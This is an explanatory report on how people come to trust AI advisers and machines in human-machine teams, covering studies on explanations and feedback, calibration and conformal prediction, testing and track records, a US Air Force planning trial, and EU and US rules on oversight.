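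The figure for explanations with feedback, 0.30, also depends on only four studies, which Berger and colleagues list in the supplement to their August 2026 preprint. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, teams of evenly matched partners did better than either partner alone even without explanations, so the 0.30 may partly reflect a favourable choice of tasks. It also does not measure what the explanations added, because it compares teams with the better partner alone, not with teams that got only feedback.

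### Two teams that did vary feedback

Other researchers have run the kind of experiment that was missing from the 74 studies. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They made each estimate alone, then could revise it after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a general explanation of the AI, an explanation of each prediction, or no explanation. They also randomly assigned whether people learned what the couples had decided.

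Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Someone who started at 40%, saw a prediction of 70% and ended at 55% had moved half the distance. Feedback reliably increased this movement, but explanations did not. Both had only modest effects on accuracy. With feedback, some people went past the AI's prediction, and others moved away from it, often after following it on an earlier couple and finding that their own first estimate had been better.

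This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes feedback will make explanations work, but people got feedback on only a dozen couples, two of them for practice. A single couple's decision is also weak evidence about whether a prediction of 60% was good. People might learn more from feedback on a task where the outcome depends less on chance.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger difference in reliability. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told some chatbots always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures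 were 38% and 48%.

One of the four experiments varied feedback directly, so the results are good evidence that people can need feedback to tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one. Being able to question the chatbot's reasoning at length did not by itself protect people from a chatbot that was wrong every time. Real systems are rarely so consistent, and an adviser that is wrong one time in ten would be much harder to recognise after five conversations.

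Many operators will get little feedback unless someone arranges it. If the vehicle takes the farm track and arrives safely, the operator learns that the detour worked but may never find out whether the bridge was blocked. A debriefing could settle some of these questions, for example by comparing reported hazards with satellite images. The operator could then review the vehicle's explanations knowing which were wrong.

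### What participants were never told

Many experiments didn't give people enough information to decide well, according to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024). The paper examines 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices, such as relying too much on the AI. Only ten gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

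The main example is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how many flights are late. If the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, the chance that a predicted delay will happen depends on how many flights are late overall. When half are late, the chance is 80%. When only one in ten is late, the AI correctly flags 8 flights in every 100 and wrongly flags 18, so the chance is 8/26, or 31%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best choice is to avoid the flight in the first case and book it in the second. Participants don't have the information to work this out, yet the researchers might still fault them for relying on the AI too much or too little.

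People also need to know how serious each kind of mistake is. Only seven of the 39 studies clearly judged participants' decisions by the same rule they had used to reward them. A participant paid a flat fee cannot know that the researchers consider a missed delay worse than a needless cancellation.

The critique does limited damage to the meta-analyses. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that one display led to more accurate decisions than another, even when participants lacked information. Haag's estimate is a comparison of this kind. But researchers can't conclude from such an experiment that people reasoned badly. The estimate also may not hold for operators who know roughly how often bridges on their route are closed and what a wasted detour costs, because they could use the same explanation better.

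### Ratings and substitute tasks

Testing real decisions is expensive, so researchers often use a proxy task, such as asking people to predict what the AI will decide. They may also ask people which explanation they prefer. The experiment with photographs of meals was part of a test of both shortcuts.

Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. Their accuracy was 64% with both kinds, but most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals and trusted them more.

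When people made the decisions themselves, most preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with lists. Accuracy in the proxy task would have shown a designer no difference between the two, and ratings from the real task would have led to choosing the worse explanation. Ratings from the proxy task favoured the better one, but this looks like luck, since they failed to predict even people's ratings in the real task.

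Buçinca and colleagues think a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a real decision can skip it. They may have accidentally produced the same effect when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention.

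Researchers still use both shortcuts. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased people's perceived understanding of an AI and perceived trust in it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asks participants to predict how an AI will classify a curve. Prediction is a sensible test for operators who must decide which missions to delegate, because they need to know what the machine will do, but it is a poor test of whether someone will notice that the message on the screen is wrong. Haag excluded prediction experiments from his analysis for comparability.

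### From single judgements to shared missions

Most of this evidence comes from conditions unlike those an operator works in. All 370 effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' data come from laboratory or online settings where people had only one task, and 332 come from single sessions. About 85% involve choosing from a fixed set of options. Some experiments recruited doctors, but many used students or online workers. Buçinca and colleagues' main experiment took participants about ten minutes.

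In 283 of the 370 cases that Berger and colleagues coded, the machine proposed one solution and the person decided what to do with it. In only two did the machine carry out its own decision unless the person stopped it, as the vehicle on the farm track does. With such a machine, doing nothing counts as acceptance, and an explanation can help only once the operator has noticed that there is something to decide.

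A mission is also a sequence of connected decisions, and average accuracy over separate cases doesn't measure how one mistake affects later decisions. Someone who misjudges one loan application can start afresh with the next, but an operator who wrongly sends the vehicle back to the bridge has changed its position, its remaining fuel and the choices available later.

These differences probably skew the results in opposite directions. Operators who work with a machine for months can learn how it behaves, so short sessions probably understate how much explanations could help them. But volunteers with nothing else to do can read every explanation, so the same experiments probably overstate how much a busy operator would take in.

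In some experiments, people cooked with agents in Overcooked or built a house with a robot in Minecraft. These experiments are closer to a real mission because each action affected the next. But they are too few and too different to pool into a useful estimate. Some measured soup deliveries and others building times, and several had only ten to twenty people in each group. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experiment has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if g is at least about 0.9. Detecting the g of 0.09 that Haag found for explanations would take nearly 2,000 people in each group.

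## Testing and track record as grounds for trust without explanations

Since explanations add so little on average, an operator might do better to judge a machine by its past performance. People mostly judge one another this way. A captain who trusts a co-pilot has flown with them and seen how they cope with bad weather, but has probably never asked how they think.

### The handler and the dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies this idea to opaque machines in high-stakes work, mainly war. Wood concludes that trust doesn't require transparency, because people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. He uses a scheme by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people ask whether a partner is capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. Testing can show three of these qualities even in a black box. A weapon that works in many kinds of trial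 is capable and reliable, and one that also holds fire when civilians are near is ethical in a loose sense. Wood doubts that a machine could be sincere.

Wood's model is the soldier who handles a combat dog. The handler has trained with the dog for a long time and can sense when it is likely to misbehave. An army can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger, and Wood thinks the same applies to AI. He wants the future handler to join in the machine's training, learn what data it trains on, watch its mistakes and deliberately try to make it fail. After a mission, the handler should help with repairs and have a say in any retraining. The handler is also responsible for what the machine does, just as a dog handler is responsible for the decision to take off the muzzle.

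In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), experts who felt overwhelmed by an agent's speed thought they had learned more by observing it than from its explanations. This is weak evidence that watching teaches people more than reading does, because the experts reported only a feeling of having learned. Familiarity may also produce trust without accurate predictions. Wood concedes that pet owners don't always predict their animals well and that a handler needs some technical knowledge too. In Kandul et al. (2023), people guessed whether a spacecraft in a computer game would land safely, and they were less accurate when an AI was flying than when a person was. They had not trained with the AI, so the result doesn't refute Wood, but it suggests that intuitions about people are a poor guide to machines.

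Wood lists other differences between dogs and machines. A machine may fail because of bad data instead of fear, so the warning signs differ. A fault in networked software can also affect many vehicles at once. Soldiers may also grow too attached to machines. One reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, although such robots are meant to keep people out of danger.

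He allows that explanations might help a handler who already knows the machine, but thinks they might instead give false security and dull the handler's instincts. He thinks only experiments can show which they do.

### What a clean record leaves out

Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives an example of how a good record can mislead. An operator learns that her machine is 90% accurate, but it fails every time visibility is poor. Both can be true if a tenth of the tests took place in fog and the machine passed all the others, so she can't rely on the 90% figure when it is foggy.

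A track record can also include errors that were counted as successes. In another of the commentary's examples, a targeting system mistakes one building for another, but the wrong building also happens to contain enemy fighters. The mission counts as a success, and nobody finds the error. An explanation that identified the building might have exposed the error.

Even a perfect record is weak evidence of a low failure rate if the record is short. Suppose the vehicle has crossed 40 fords without trouble. If its chance of failing at each ford is p, the probability of 40 clean crossings is (1 − p)⁴⁰. When p is 7%, that probability is about 5%, so we can't confidently rule out a failure rate of one in 14. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean crossings, all at fords like the ones the vehicle will cross next.

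Retraining resets this count to zero. Developers can rerun the old tests on the new version, and a high compatibility score would justify keeping some of the operator's trust, but only for the kinds of case retested. The Brookings commentary notes that continuous testing of a machine that keeps learning is expensive and slow. A handler who took part in the retraining would at least know the machine had changed, but would still need new experience with it.

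### Checking confidence against results

A track record gives one average for all cases, while a confidence score applies to a single output. Scores are calibrated if they match the results, so that 80% of the reports given 80% confidence turn out to be right. Anyone with a list of past reports and outcomes can check this. Here is an invented list of 200 hazard reports from the vehicle.

| Stated confidence | Reports | Right | Share right | Gap |
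|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% | 2 points |
| 80% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 8 points |
| 95% | 100 | 81 | 81% | 14 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the reports:

0.25 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.095

The stated confidence is therefore off by 9.5 points on average. With only 50 reports, the gap in the middle row could easily be due to chance, but the gap in the bottom row is very unlikely to be. The bottom row's gap is also the most dangerous, because an operator is least likely to check a report marked 95%.

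Developers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the network. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

With T = 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%, which matches the record. The 80% becomes 67% and the 60% becomes 55%, both a little too low, but the average error falls to about 3 points. Developers should then check the corrected scores on new reports, because they chose T to fit the old ones.

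A calibrated score can still lack what Lee and See call resolution. The vehicle was right in 148 of the 200 cases, so a display that always showed 74% would be perfectly calibrated on this list but would give right and wrong reports the same score. People gain little from seeing scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones, as on the law questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

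### Sets of possible answers

The machine can also display every answer that it can't reasonably exclude. A technique called conformal prediction produces such sets and guarantees how often they contain the right answer. For a hit rate of 90%, it works like this:

1. Developers collect 99 cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. They record the probability the model gave to the right answer in each case.
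3. They sort these 99 probabilities and take the tenth lowest as the cut-off.
4. For each new case, the display lists every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. The vehicle detects a dark band across the bridge and scores a gap in the deck at 0.55, a shadow at 0.30, standing water at 0.10 and fresh tar at 0.05. The display lists "gap or shadow", so the operator knows what to look for in the camera picture. In better light, the gap might score 0.93 and be the only item listed.

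The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, the probability the model gives to its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The display leaves out the right answer only if this probability is in one of the ten lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. For n cases and a miss rate of α, the cut-off is the α(n + 1)th lowest probability, with α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce lists too long to be of much use.

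But the 90% is an average over all cases. If four fifths of the reports come in good light and their sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, the figure for the remaining fifth, at dusk, could be as low as 58%. Sets with only one answer may also be right less than 90% of the time. Developers can set a separate cut-off for dusk if they have enough dusk cases, but the guarantee doesn't hold for any cut-off in conditions unlike those in which they collected the cases.

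Developers can recalibrate prediction sets after retraining much faster than a handler can adjust their instincts. They can run the new version on the same 99 cases, provided it didn't train on them, and calculate a new cut-off in minutes. The operator can keep reading the display the same way, although the sets may get longer or shorter.

### Warning people where the machine is weak

A warning about a known weakness fits into one sentence of a briefing, and operators can use it without reading anything during the mission. Suppose the vehicle is right 90% of the time in good light but only 40% of the time when the sun is low, which is the case for a fifth of its reports. An operator who accepts every report will be right 80% of the time. An operator who is right 60% of the time without the vehicle, and who knows to ignore it when the sun is low, will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%,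 of the time.

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, tested this idea in two experiments. People supervised a changing process with an AI's help, and the researchers told some of them in advance about a specific weakness of the AI. Those who were warned did better than those who had the same help without the warning, particularly when the AI was wrong. The warning did not reduce their trust in the AI once they had worked with it. The second, more demanding experiment added a group that worked by hand, and people with AI support generally did better than this group.

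Rieger and colleagues call the AI with the warning "explainable", but the warning described a limit of the system rather than the reasons for any particular output. This may be why it helped where many explanations fail. A reason for a wrong output can make people more likely to believe it, whereas a warning helps them know when to look for themselves. The result on trust should also reassure suppliers who worry that admitting a fault will put customers off.

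The researchers already knew the weakness they warned about, but a developer has to find it first. One method is to fit a small decision tree to the model's past errors. The tree's branches show which conditions go with mistakes, such as a low sun combined with a dark band on the road. The tree can include only conditions that somebody recorded, and it needs updating whenever the model changes.

### The US Air Force's planning trial

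DASH 3, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming in 2025, is an example of how the results of a military test reach the public. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that six companies and an Air Force team brought planning tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British operators tried them. The tools produced courses of action for a battle, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling and air defence suppression it would need.

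The tools took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19. Of the best machine solutions, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced. This is strong evidence that the tools could save planners a lot of time. One operator who had been sceptical said some outputs were about "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

For an operator looking at one of these plans, 97% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that it is viable, but only if the plan comes from the best tool and the situation resembles the trial. The simulation did not fully include weather, for example. Staff manually announced its effects, such as a closed airfield, so an operator with a storm approaching can't assume that the figure still holds.

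The best performer's figure may also be partly luck. If seven tools were each viable 90% of the time and produced 30 plans each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one scored 29 out of 30 (roughly 97%) or better. DVIDS does not give the number of plans, so readers can't judge how large this effect might be.

The operator also can't use the 97% figure to tell which three plans in every hundred are bad. Suppose an operator who reviews 100 plans catches 80% of the bad ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones. The operator then rejects about 12 plans, 10 of them by mistake. If human plans, 48% of which are viable, replace the rejected ones, the share of viable plans falls from 97% to 93%. If the operator asks the machine for new plans instead, the share rises to 99%, provided the new plans don't have the same faults as the old ones.

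*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks what reasons there are, other than ethical and legal ones, to involve a person when the AI is more accurate. In DASH 3, one reason is that a viable plan may not be what the commander wants. People can also check parts of a plan directly, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel for the route. To do that, the operator needs to see the plan's figures and assumptions more than the software's reasons for choosing it.

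### What the rules require

Laws and regulations can require a supplier to state a system's capabilities and limits. Because this duty concerns how the system performs over many cases, the supplier can meet it largely with test results. The law can also require an explanation of a decision in a single case, which no test score can provide. The EU's AI Act includes both requirements, and the two duties are owed to different people.

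| Article | Who benefits | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Instructions that cover its accuracy, limits, foreseeable risks and planned changes, and help with interpreting its output |
| 14 | The person overseeing it | A design that lets them understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

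Article 86 helps someone whose loan application fails, but not the loan officer who has to decide whether to accept the machine's recommendation. Articles 13 and 14 come closer to what an operator needs, though they don't require a reason for every output.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system start later, so its practical effect before then is doubtful.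 Suppliers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but the amendment only requires them to take measures that support this understanding.

Many machines in human-machine teams fall outside these articles. The Act exempts systems built only for military use. *Osborne Clarke's AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that only a few articles apply directly to products in one part of the Act's first annex. That part includes civil aviation and, since the amendment, machinery. Rules for those sectors have to supply the equivalent requirements.

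In aviation, this is the job of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA (2026) classifies AI as level 1 if it assists a person, level 2 if it acts automatically under a person's oversight, and level 3 if it works with little or no live human intervention. The agency's 2024 guidance introduced human-AI teaming at level 2. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, and in June 2026 it published further draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and level 3.

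The agency wants users to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, with a level of explanation that suits the situation. Its suggested questions for regulators include what a system should not be used for and how its owner will detect if its performance declines in service. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Under its approach, a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, so a supplier could avoid some work by making the output easy to check. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. According to *Halldale's Navigating the Runway*, it considers black boxes unsuitable where nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions. That standard would exclude many of the machines Wood wants to give to handlers.

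US defence policy puts more weight on testing and human judgement. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing, and for new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. It also requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its developers built it. Wood points out that the directive doesn't specify how they are to acquire this understanding, and he offers the handler's training as one way. Tucker (2026) similarly reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its people are comfortable with AI agents.
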